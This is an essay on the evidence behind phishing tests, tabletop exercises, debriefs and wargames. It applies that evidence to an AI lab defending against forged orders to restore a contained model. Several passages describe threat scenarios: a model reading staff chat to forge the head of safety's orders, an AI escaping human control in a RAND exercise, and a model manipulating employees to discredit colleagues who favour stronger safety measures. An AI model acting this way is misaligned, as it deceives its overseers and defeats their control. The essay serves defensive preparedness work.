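In practice the reports are not independent, because a convincing email fools many people at once. If half of all forgeries are so good that nobody reports them, and each recipient of the other half has a 10% chance of reporting, the average reporting rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 people reports falls to about 50%. The simple calculation therefore overstates the chance that someone will report a skilled attacker's email.

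A report also has to arrive in time. In the 2021 study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate from this that if a real campaign reached 100 employees of a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told their reports were correct reported more. At the financial technology firm, 17 fake emails received both reports and clicks. The first report came before the first click for nine of them, and training didn't significantly improve those odds.

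The engineer doesn't have this protection, because an attacker can send the forged order to only one person. The chance of a report is then the chance that this one person reports it. The hackers who impersonated AI policy experts in July 2026 wrote to fewer than ten people. Fast reporting doesn't help either, since the first person to act on the message is also the only person who could have reported it. A lab can't rely on the most alert member of a large group to catch the message, so it needs a check that works even when an ordinary engineer is tired.

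The lab could recover some of the group's advantage by making sure that other people see the order. The person named on a forged order is the most likely to recognise the forgery, but normally never receives a copy. If the lab's systems automatically phoned the head of safety whenever someone tried to restore a model on the head of safety's authority, a forgery would have to fool two people instead of one. The call would have to go to a phone number that neither the sender nor the model could change.

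Reports also include many false alarms. In the 2021 study, roughly half of the reported emails that were not part of the test were harmless. Software sorted most of them, so the IT department had to examine only one or two a day.

### What secret tests do to trust

On 14 December 2020, employees of the web company GoDaddy received an email promising a $650 holiday bonus in place of the cancelled party. To get it, they had to fill in a form by the end of the week. About 500 clicked, and two days later they learned that the email was a phishing test. GoDaddy apologised and admitted that it needed to "be more sensitive to our employees", CBS News reported.

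The offer was cruel in a year when many families were short of money, but the test was also badly designed. According to the local news site The Copper Courier, the email came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain. Employees who checked the sender, as security courses recommend, would have been reassured. Employees mainly learned that their employer would lie to them about pay.

CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, advises against running tests in secret and against punishing people who fail. It argues that secret tests make staff feel watched and lead them to see the security team, which they should be turning to for help, as "the enemy". This advice is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the guide suggests. When CREST researchers began their own survey work on simulated phishing, they noted that nobody had directly tested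 some of the claims about lost trust and reduced reporting.

Employees interviewed for the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues were more favourable. Most of the 25 accepted the tests, and one said it was better to make the mistake with an internal email than with a real one. But the company had been running tests for years, and only about one in eight of the people it invited agreed to an interview, so the angriest employees may well not have taken part.

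The main argument for unannounced tests is that announced ones can't measure how people usually behave. Lain and colleagues argue that people will act differently if they know researchers are watching. An engineer who expects a forged order on Tuesday night will probably phone to check it, even if they usually wouldn't.

Several of these organisations compromised. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that tests took place but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The financial technology firm ruled out distressing subjects such as a family emergency. In the 2024 study, the company explained the experiment to everyone afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 14 people did.

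Lain and colleagues also suggest replacing some secret tests with emails that are labelled as practice and ask the reader to do something, such as report them. They compare this to fire drills, which began as surprises and became scheduled events. This would be an easy way for a lab to practise the phone call often enough to keep it familiar. The lab could then use occasional unannounced tests to check whether staff have formed the habit.

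When a large company tests thousands of people, researchers can publish the results without identifying anyone, but when a lab tests the only engineer on a night shift, the whole team will soon know who failed. The engineer has to believe beforehand that failing carries no penalty, or they may hide the mistake. If they followed a forged order in a real incident, the lab would need to hear about it within minutes.

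## What tabletop exercises and emergency drills achieve

A simulated phishing email tests one decision by one person. In an emergency exercise, staff can practice more of a lab's response to a forged order, such as finding the plan, reaching the right people and agreeing who may restore a model. Hospitals and ambulance services hold these exercises regularly, and researchers have evaluated many of them. Participants usually know the plan better and feel more prepared afterwards. It is much less clear whether they act better in a later emergency, because researchers have seldom been able to check.

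### What the studies measured

Many evaluations use the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts the effects of training into four levels. "Reaction" is what participants thought of the training, "learning" is what they know afterwards, "behaviour" is what they later do at work, and "results" are the effects on the organisation. An engineer who can recite the rule about phoning the head of safety has shown learning but not behaviour.

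Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, applied the model to 13 studies of exercises for people who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reaction and ten measured learning, but only two looked at later behaviour. One followed up responders to a real bombing. The other recorded that participants had taken on jobs such as departmental preparedness coordinator, which suggests that they stayed interested but reveals little about how they would act in an emergency. That study also counted further runs of its own course as an effect on the organisation. Only one of the 13 studies tested whether people remembered what they had learned, and it did so after just a week.

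Earlier reviews found much the same. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, covered far more studies but could not tell whether the gains lasted or improved the response to real emergencies. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for lessons on how to run exercises well. Ten of the 15 studies they reviewed described a single exercise, and only six reported enough about their methods to meet more than half the criteria on a standard quality checklist.

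Cybersecurity is closer to a lab's problem, but the evidence there is no better. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and kept 14. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those three went beyond informal comments from observers and facilitators. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, covered all kinds of training, from lectures to games.

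| Review | What it covers | What the studies mostly measured | Evidence on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues, 2017 | 86 studies of health emergency exercises | Knowledge, confidence, and gaps in plans | A few studies |
| Vykopal and colleagues, 2024 | 14 papers on tabletop exercises in computing | Participants' own reflections | Little systematic data, even on learning |
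| Prümmer and colleagues, 2024 | 142 papers on cybersecurity training, 89 of which tested it | Knowledge (32 papers) | 27 papers observed behaviour, mostly by asking people to spot fake emails, links or websites |
| Chambers and colleagues, 2025 | 15 studies of public health exercises | Participants' feedback | Described as an underdeveloped area of research |
| Prashanth and colleagues, 2026 | 13 studies of tabletop exercises for mass casualties | Reaction (10 studies) and learning (10 studies) | 2 studies |

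Researchers rely on participants' feedback because it is easy to collect, and they sometimes word their questions as though participants could judge the results of the exercise. For example, *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on a tabletop exercise held in several countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They may have been right, but they answered at the end of the exercise, before any of them had used what they learned.

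The reviews also group together very different exercises. Prashanth and colleagues divide tabletop exercises into three kinds. Some rehearse a fixed procedure, such as deciding which casualties to treat first. Others practise decisions within a team, and the rest test how well several organisations work together. The forged order could call for all three, since the engineer has a procedure to follow, the safety team has to decide what to do next, and the lab may need to warn its outside evaluators. But a day spent on coordination between leaders and evaluators would give the engineer no practice at making the phone call.

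Rehearsing a procedure allows someone to score it. In one study that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, ambulance staff took four to eleven minutes to work through each set of imaginary casualties from a bus crash. A lab could make the engineer's check just as short and score it the same way, by recording whether the engineer phoned, whether the number came from the staff directory, and how long the check took.

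### Knowing a rule and following it

Researchers have studied cybersecurity training enough to compare its effect on knowledge with its effect on behaviour. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pools 69 studies and reports the results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. A d of zero means training made no difference. A d of 1 means the average trained person did better than about 84% of untrained people, if scores follow a bell curve.

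Training had an effect size (d) of 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour. Its effect on behaviour itself was only 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so it could be due to chance. The average trained person knew more than about 85% of untrained people but behaved more safely than only about 64% of them.

Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training shows "a clear inability" to change behaviour. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the margin of error includes both no effect and an effect large enough for any lab to want. The figures would also fit a small benefit, like the real but small one that the large hospital experiment in the previous section found from phishing training.

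Even the good results call for caution. The earlier review by Prümmer and colleagues included 89 papers that tested training, and 62 of them reported that it worked. But only 13 of the 89 used random assignment, while 67 used weaker designs, such as testing the same people before and after. Half of the studies had fewer than about 100 participants. Only six papers explicitly mentioned repeating the training, although repetition is the main feature of a drill.

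One trial in that review resembles a tabletop exercise because its participants discussed information security in groups. They reported safer behaviour than a control group did, and the difference was still there six months later, which is a long follow-up for this research. But these were self-reports, and Hofling's study of nurses is a reason not to rely on them.

In most tabletop exercises, participants say what their team would do. To narrow the gap, Vykopal and colleagues propose having them carry out the action in simulation, for instance by asking another team for something, while observers check whether they follow the plan. The engineer would then have to find the number, dial it and explain the problem to a colleague who had just woken up, which turns part of the discussion into a drill.

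A drill need not be expensive or put a real model's containment at risk. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed hospital exercises that use simple materials in place of actors and ambulances. They found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale exercises, including practice in communicating and making decisions under time pressure. A lab could probably use a dummy restore button and still learn whether the engineer presses it.

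### The staff who had rehearsed before the Manchester bombing

The best evidence on rehearsal and a later emergency comes from Manchester, where two exercises happened to precede a real attack in 2017. On 22 March, 108 health managers and staff took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise about two simultaneous disasters. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bomb and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

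Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not. Those who had rehearsed felt better prepared by their training, but this was the only statistically significant difference among 18 comparisons. The two groups rated their own performance almost the same, and about nine in ten people in each group had been clear about their main role.

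In interviews, some staff described specific things they had done because of the exercises. One person had learned in the Socrates exercise to keep space free in the operating theatre for head injuries, and said, "I behaved differently that night". Another said they panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card with instructions and "fell into training mode". Staff had also found a problem with blood supplies during the exercise, and the solution worked well on the night of the attack.

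The most persuasive account concerns a system-wide decision to use a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, which managers were still developing when the bomb went off. According to one interviewee, they would not have used it without the confidence they had gained from seeing it work in the Socrates exercise. Because the plan already set out how many patients each hospital could take, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each one to ask.

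Carrying out the response seems to have helped more than discussing it. Of the 28 people who took part in Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who attended Elsa said the same of it, and three of those five had also attended Socrates. These samples are very small, and Elsa was designed mainly for commanders, while most of the people surveyed had hands-on roles. Still, the results are consistent with the gap between knowledge and behaviour in cybersecurity training.

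Skryabina and colleagues give detailed evidence that exercises improved the response, but it consists of what responders said about themselves after a night on which many of them had worked heroically. They call it "strong objective evidence", but it is strong evidence only that people felt better prepared, and moderate evidence that some of them made better decisions.

It also applies only partly to a lab. Everyone in Manchester knew there was an emergency, and nobody was trying to mislead the staff. In the exercises, people learned to trust a shared plan and act on it without extra phone calls. The engineer needs almost the opposite habit of stopping to make a call that the message says is unnecessary. The action card is easier to copy. A card next to the restore controls that lists whom to phone, and what to do if nobody answers, could help an engineer who has panicked, provided the model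 can't edit it.

The timing of the exercises may have mattered as much as their content. They took place two months before the attack, and staff said they were still fresh in everyone's mind. The person who found the action card wasn't sure the response would have gone as well after six months. NHS England's standards require hospitals to test their emergency communications at least every six months, hold a desktop exercise every year and run a major live exercise every three years. A lab could similarly practise the engineer's phone call much more often than it rehearses the whole emergency.

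### Why such comparisons can mislead

A comparison like the one in Manchester has a selection problem. Nobody assigned people to the exercises at random, so those who took part may already have differed from their colleagues. They may have been keener on emergency work or had managers who took it more seriously, and so might have felt better prepared even without the exercises. The two groups had similar lengths of experience, but a survey can't easily measure enthusiasm. Answering the survey was voluntary, and anyone ashamed of their performance had a reason not to reply.

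Another problem could instead hide a real benefit. Staff who had rehearsed worked alongside staff who had not. One of the rehearsed staff recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the trained staff passed on what they had learned, both groups would have performed better and the comparison would show no difference. Skryabina and colleagues suggest that help from experienced coworkers may explain why the ratings were so similar.

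A hospital can send some of its staff to an exercise and let the rest follow their lead, but the engineer on the night shift is alone. If only half of the on-call engineers have rehearsed, the lab's protection depends on which of them is working when the forged order arrives.

Comparing whole organisations would be even harder. A lab that runs drills probably also has more safety staff, better monitoring and leaders who worry about this kind of attack. If it handled a forged order better than a rival did, the monitoring might be the reason, not the drill. Public records are unlikely to show whether the drill helped. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, published in October 2026, maps public evidence on how ready European countries are for health emergencies. Of its 21 observations about exercises and learning, seven drew on a completed exercise and only one on a real event.

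Emergencies are also too rare to study with ordinary statistics. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes this point about public health in the United States, where governments had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data on which programmes worked.

A lab can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random which engineers practise first and later sending all of them a staged order. But one test would probably involve too few engineers to show whether the drill worked. Suppose the lab drills ten of its 20 on-call engineers, and some months later eight of them check the staged order, compared with five of the other ten. If the drill had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 35% of the time. Several labs would have to pool their results, or one lab would have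 to repeat the test many times, before anyone could be confident that the drill had worked.

### Going over what happened

The evidence is much better for the after-action review, or debrief, in which people discuss what they did in an exercise, why they did it and what they would change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found an average effect on performance of d = 0.67. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and inside and outside medicine.

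They describe this as an improvement of about 25%. The figure appears to describe a change in rank, since a d of 0.67 would move an average performer from the middle of the comparison group to above about 75% of it. It doesn't mean that people made a quarter fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, included 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect. They counted several kinds of training outcome, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so the larger effect does not mean that debriefs have become more effective. The table lists these results with those for cybersecurity training.

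| Source | What people had done | What researchers measured | d | Average person did better than this share of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prümmer and colleagues | Cybersecurity training | Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 85% |
| Prümmer and colleagues | Cybersecurity training | Behaviour | 0.36, possibly zero | 64% |
| Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Debriefs | Performance of a task | 0.67 | 75% |
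| Keiser and Arthur | Debriefs | Several training outcomes | 0.79 | 79% |

A discussion after an exercise would count as a debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's study only if it met four conditions. Participants had to work out some of the lessons themselves, so the study excluded sessions in which a coach simply told people how to improve. The purpose had to be learning rather than judgement, because people who expect punishment become defensive and share less. The discussion also had to concern specific events and draw on more than one source of information, such as several team members or a video.

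An AI lab is well placed to meet the last of these conditions because its systems can log when the order arrived, when the engineer opened it, whether anyone called the head of safety and when somebody pressed the restore button. Keiser and Arthur found that such objective records consistently made reviews more effective, as did matching the review to whoever had done the task, whether an individual or a team. Some of the best results came from groups that ran their own reviews using these records, so a lab may not need to hire a specialist facilitator for every short drill.

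The evidence is less clear on how tightly to script the review. Highly structured reviews worked better than loose ones in military studies, but the two worked about equally well in health care. On-call engineers resemble hospital staff in some ways and soldiers in others, so a lab could reasonably start with a short list of questions and see whether it helps.

These results may not fully apply to forged orders. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's measures of performance included simulator reports, game scores, hospital records and ratings of people's work. In tasks like these, people's next attempt is usually similar to the one they have just discussed, whereas a forger would try something different. If the first exercise used an email from the head of safety and the review focused on its odd wording, the engineer might be no better prepared for a phone call from a supposed evaluator. This is another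 reason for the review to focus on the check rather than the clues.

The averages also don't separately measure questioning a superior, the skill that matters most here. The engineer would need it if a model had misled the real head of safety, who then confirmed the order by phone. A drill could test this by having a real leader deliberately give a mistaken order, so that the engineer has to say it looks wrong and ask what it is based on.

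In the review afterwards, an engineer may not want to say "I thought you would be angry" in front of the head of safety. It might be better for the engineer and a few colleagues to talk first without managers, and for the leader to begin the joint discussion by describing their own mistakes. This is a reasonable guess from the finding that people learn more when they don't fear punishment, but the debrief studies did not test it on orders from a boss.

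### Lessons that nobody acts on

Organisations often fail to fix the problems that a good review identifies. Skryabina and colleagues note that health exercises and real disasters keep turning up the same lessons, which suggests that organisations did not act on them the first time. ASPR TRACIE, a US government resource centre, describes a 2012 review that found the same problems in many reports written after real incidents.

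Some lessons from exercises are easy to act on. In Manchester, staff had only two months between the exercises and the bombing, but they dealt with what one of them called "easy to fix niggles", which let them concentrate on getting blood to patients on the night. Research on organisational learning calls this single-loop learning, because it corrects a particular fault without changing the underlying arrangement. Double-loop learning also questions the policies and assumptions that allowed the fault to matter. Skryabina and colleagues say organisations often miss the chance to do this, partly because the deeper causes are hard to identify and partly because of weak management.

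Suppose a lab's drill shows that an engineer had an old phone number for the head of safety and restored the model after failing to get through. Correcting the number would take a minute. The lab should also ask why one person could restore the model alone at night, and why the engineer wasn't required to wait after failing to reach anyone. Those questions are less comfortable because the changes may cost money or slow down ordinary work, and the people who must approve them may have designed the system.

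Keeping an exercise's results secret makes its lessons easier to ignore. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and did not publish the results at the time. In *Pandemic Exercises* (Holdeman), a former emergency management director for King County in Washington State argues that such results should be made public. He suspects that officials feared the findings would expose a weakness they had no answer for. A company about to release a model or sell shares would face a similar temptation to keep its findings quiet.

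Labs have a better excuse than health departments for keeping their findings secret, because an attacker or a model could read about a weakness and exploit it, while a virus can't. A lab could store the findings where its models can't reach them and publish a summary after fixing the weaknesses.

A lab would still need someone to make sure the problems a drill reveals are fixed. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says there must be a system for learning from exercises. For a lab, this could be as simple as assigning each problem a named person and a deadline, then repeating the part of the drill that went wrong. The repeat matters most because a manager can mark a task as finished without anyone knowing whether an engineer can now reach the head of safety at two in the morning.

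## What wargames can and cannot show

In most emergency exercises, nobody works against the participants. An engineer might practise phoning the head of safety before restoring a model's access. This is a useful habit, but a forger who runs into it will look for a way round it, perhaps by sending the forged order while the head of safety is on a plane. A wargame adds an opposing player who can do this, which makes it a good way to find out where a plan fails against someone who adapts. It is poor at estimating how often the plan would fail in real life.

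### How a game produces evidence

In a wargame, players take roles, receive a scenario and decide what to do within rules that limit each side's options. An umpire, or a group of umpires that military planners call the white cell, decides the outcome, and the players respond to it. Many games involve no maps or model ships. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that hers are "more like a National Security Council sitting around a table".

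In a lab's version, one team might play the on-call engineer, the head of safety and an outside evaluator, while another plays the model under investigation. Suppose the model's team announces that it will read the staff chat and forge an order in the head of safety's writing style. The umpire has to decide whether the model could do that. The result depends partly on what the umpire believes about models, because the forged order will probably be convincing if the umpire allows the move, and the lab may win easily otherwise.

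One play of a game is one observation, however many people take part, because teammates persuade each other and an early decision affects everything after it. If engineers would obey a forged order a quarter of the time, a lab that played the game five times would have a 24% chance of seeing nobody obey. But one play can reveal a flaw in a plan, and the lab only has to see the flaw once to fix it.

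In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider recommend wargames for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. They emphasise the games' "ecological validity", or how closely the conditions resemble those in which people really make such decisions. They also say that political scientists have had little guidance on how to use wargames.

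The main disagreement about wargames is whether they should be repeatable. Many experienced designers want a game to be as realistic as possible, with an inventive opponent and few restrictions. Such a game never unfolds the same way twice, so nobody can be sure what caused the result. Other researchers prefer to run one simple game many times and change a single detail. This makes causes easier to identify, but the designer may have to remove the opponent to keep every play comparable. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants governments to fund more of these experimental games as a source of evidence about behaviour.

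### A nuclear crisis played by 115 teams

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one of the first large games of this experimental kind, run to find out whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. The 580 players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six people, and each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

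The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group was in both situations, and a fourth in neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
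|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Only teams with a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Many experts had expected the frightened teams to be the most dangerous, because a country that fears losing its weapons might use them first. If the groups were the same size, the percentages mean that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. That is a small number, but a nine-to-none split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

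Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They described the cyber weapon and the weakness in nearly identical, uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their plans.

A lab's staff could make a similar mistake about their own controls. An engineer who is sure they can cut off a model again at any moment may be less careful about restoring its access. This is only an analogy, but a lab could test whether it holds by telling half the teams in a game that the shutdown tool is reliable and the other half that it sometimes fails.

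Some teams that feared an attack on their command system gave junior commanders, or even a computer, the authority to launch. This protected them if they lost contact with their leaders but made an accidental launch more likely. A lab worried about forged orders might also be tempted to let on-call staff act alone, even to restore a model.

In later work, Schneider (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how a network's structure affects what an attacker can do. Highly centralised command is efficient, but it gives the attacker an obvious target. A lab where one head of safety approves every restoration has this problem, since a forger needs to imitate only one person.

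The experiment's percentages can't serve as forecasts, because it left a lot out to keep its comparisons clear. The teams faced no live opponent and no umpire, and their choices in the first scenario had no effect on the second. They only wrote down what their country would do, so their answers are closer to what the nursing students said when they claimed they would refuse Dr Smith's order than to what the nurses did when they picked up the medicine. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect in the game, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

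Other experimental games have found no effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which a US think tank varied what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI made no observable difference to their strategy. A lab that runs a game should be willing to accept a finding that the detail it was worried about made no difference.

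### How Millennium Challenge sank a fleet and refloated it

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week, $250 million exercise with more than 13,500 service members, to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. A team of 350 played the American side, and 90 people played the enemy, a Persian Gulf country that resembled Iraq or Iran (Zenko 2015, *Millennium Challenge*). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the enemy side. General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, had promised "free play" in which the enemy could win.

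The American side opened with an ultimatum to surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in what he said was "five, maybe ten minutes".

Van Riper also kept his plans from an opponent that was good at intercepting messages. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lamps, according to his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The officials running the exercise assumed that once the Americans destroyed his communications, he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could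 intercept. They gave up this assumption only after detailed briefings. Umpires at a lab could similarly assume that a model will send its forgeries through the channel the lab already monitors.

After the attack, Kernan ordered the umpires to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing and were available for only 36 hours. But the umpires then forbade Van Riper's side to shoot at the arriving transport aircraft and told it to leave its air defences in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. Later they had it script the surrender of two islands so that the Americans had to capture only the other two. When the Americans couldn't find an enemy general, the umpires scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

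Even the number of ships lost was in dispute. The umpires counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet the Americans needed to continue. A retired naval officer who reviewed the simulation results found far heavier losses, though a later check showed that one American cruiser had been lost only because of a software fault.

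From 29 July the exercise director also sent orders for the enemy forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff and stepped down as commander. Players at a lab could be just as confused if the people running a game started giving them real instructions during a scenario about false instructions.

Kernan and other senior officials defended the exercise, saying that it had validated all 11 of the main ideas and that winning or losing was not the point. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "I absolutely believe that it was not rigged." In its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But according to Zenko, the same report states that the umpires restricted the enemy until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured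 an American victory.

The defence is partly right. Refloating the ships let thousands of people practise the landing they had come for, and the American side did better against later attacks. The mistake was to treat what happened afterwards as a test of the ideas. If a forged message gets a model restored in the first ten minutes of a lab's game, the organisers can sensibly reset the game so that everyone else can practise. They should still record the first result as a failure of the plan, even if the second round succeeds.

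Van Riper had a stake in the outcome too. He was already a prominent critic of the ideas being tested, and much of the popular story comes from him. But the command that ran the exercise admitted the scripting, even though it had strong reasons not to.

The National Security Archive (2024) says that its researcher Nate Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and that the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

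### When a game gets the credit for a change

Proud Prophet, a secret American game in 1983 about war with the Soviet Union, is the best-known example of a wargame said to have changed policy. The strategist Paul Bracken wrote in 2012 that it ended in a nuclear catastrophe and persuaded senior officials to abandon some of their ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war.

This is plausible, especially if the planners watched their plans fail. But it is hard to separate the game's influence from that of other events at the time. The nuclear freeze movement was pressuring the government, and a NATO exercise that November appears to have alarmed Soviet leaders. A claim published almost thirty years later is weak evidence of what changed officials' minds. Stronger evidence would be a plan from before the game, a revised plan from soon after it, and a record from the time attributing the revision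 to the game.

A Hollywood film from the same year may have had a similar influence. Schneider and colleagues say that *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the nuclear command system, inspired President Reagan to order a review of the system's digital weaknesses. A presidential directive on the subject followed in 1984. If a film can get leaders to take a danger seriously, a vivid game probably can too, but this influence doesn't show that either one depicts the danger accurately.

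Millennium Challenge also changed at least one person's behaviour. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded the fleet that Van Riper sank, called it a "watershed 'eureka' moment". He told Zenko that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. The number is Bell's own estimate, but it describes something he did over several years, and most evaluations of exercises lack such evidence of later behaviour.

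### Games about AI emergencies

Three sets of published exercises come closer to a lab's problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about governments and companies racing to build very powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise at RAND about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation that began with a possible loss of control at a lab.

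| Exercise | Who played | Deception by players | Doubts about a source | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 groups, four of them from AI companies | Common, but no forged message reported | Players struggled to trust each other's promises | Not measured |
| RAND | Four groups, 50 people in all | None reported | Everyone debated who was behind the attack, and one group doubted its communications | Not measured |
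| Institute for Security and Technology | People at a technology symposium in Washington | None reported | Teams debated how to verify intelligence | None reported |

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. The teams choose their moves at the same time and may keep them secret. A facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. In most games, players behaved well in public and broke the rules in private. In one typical move, a company signs a treaty to hold back its AI research until the safety work is finished, then continues the research in secret.

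A phone call to the company would not expose this deception, because the company really did sign the treaty. Somebody would have to inspect its work, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players rarely prioritized audits.

No team delayed releasing the most powerful kind of AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about the risks and had argued for safety earlier in the same game. This doesn't show that real executives would do the same, because the rules encouraged it. Teams had victory conditions to meet, and the facilitator sometimes privately asked teams that had reached an agreement whether they wanted to cheat. Companies usually raced ahead, but the designers had built the game so that they would unless governments acted early.

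The data are weak as well. They are mainly the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They believe that playing the game changed people's views about AI, but they call this an impression and say that a separate study with surveys and interviews was under way.

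The RAND exercise was a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame, because the players' decisions in the first half did not change the second. Participants, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no indication of who was responsible.

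Their answers depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves in Asia. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could not easily deter China and seek its help at the same time. The engineer has a smaller version of this problem, since a lab would respond differently to a deceptive model, an outside attacker and a muddled but genuine order.

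The players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The engineer could take a similar measure without first working out who wrote the message, by leaving a model disconnected until an authorised person confirms the order.

In the second half, the organisers told the players that AI agents had carried out the attack. In a harder version, that announcement would have been false, or the AI would have planted evidence against China. One of the four groups pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks, so the government would need a trusted way to communicate. But that group only had to identify the problem, and no player had to reach a colleague through a channel that might carry false messages.

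The Institute for Security and Technology ran its simulation on 8 April 2025. Participants played foreign governments and US agencies such as the CIA, and had to act on incomplete intelligence about the lab. Signs of foreign interference then added to the confusion. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The institute published no figures on what the teams decided, so the simulation is better evidence that people found the problem hard than of how they would handle it.

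All three exercises are about governments or whole companies. Even the four groups from AI companies worked on global strategy, and nobody had to decide whether to restore one model on a colleague's word. OpenAI's unpublished exercises might include such a decision.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a written scenario about manipulation inside a lab. In it, a model wins employees' trust by giving them useful scientific ideas, then helps its allies in the company argue that they should have more power and that colleagues who want stronger safety measures can't be trusted. Wasil and colleagues wrote the scenario to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to such an emergency, and they recommend regular drills.

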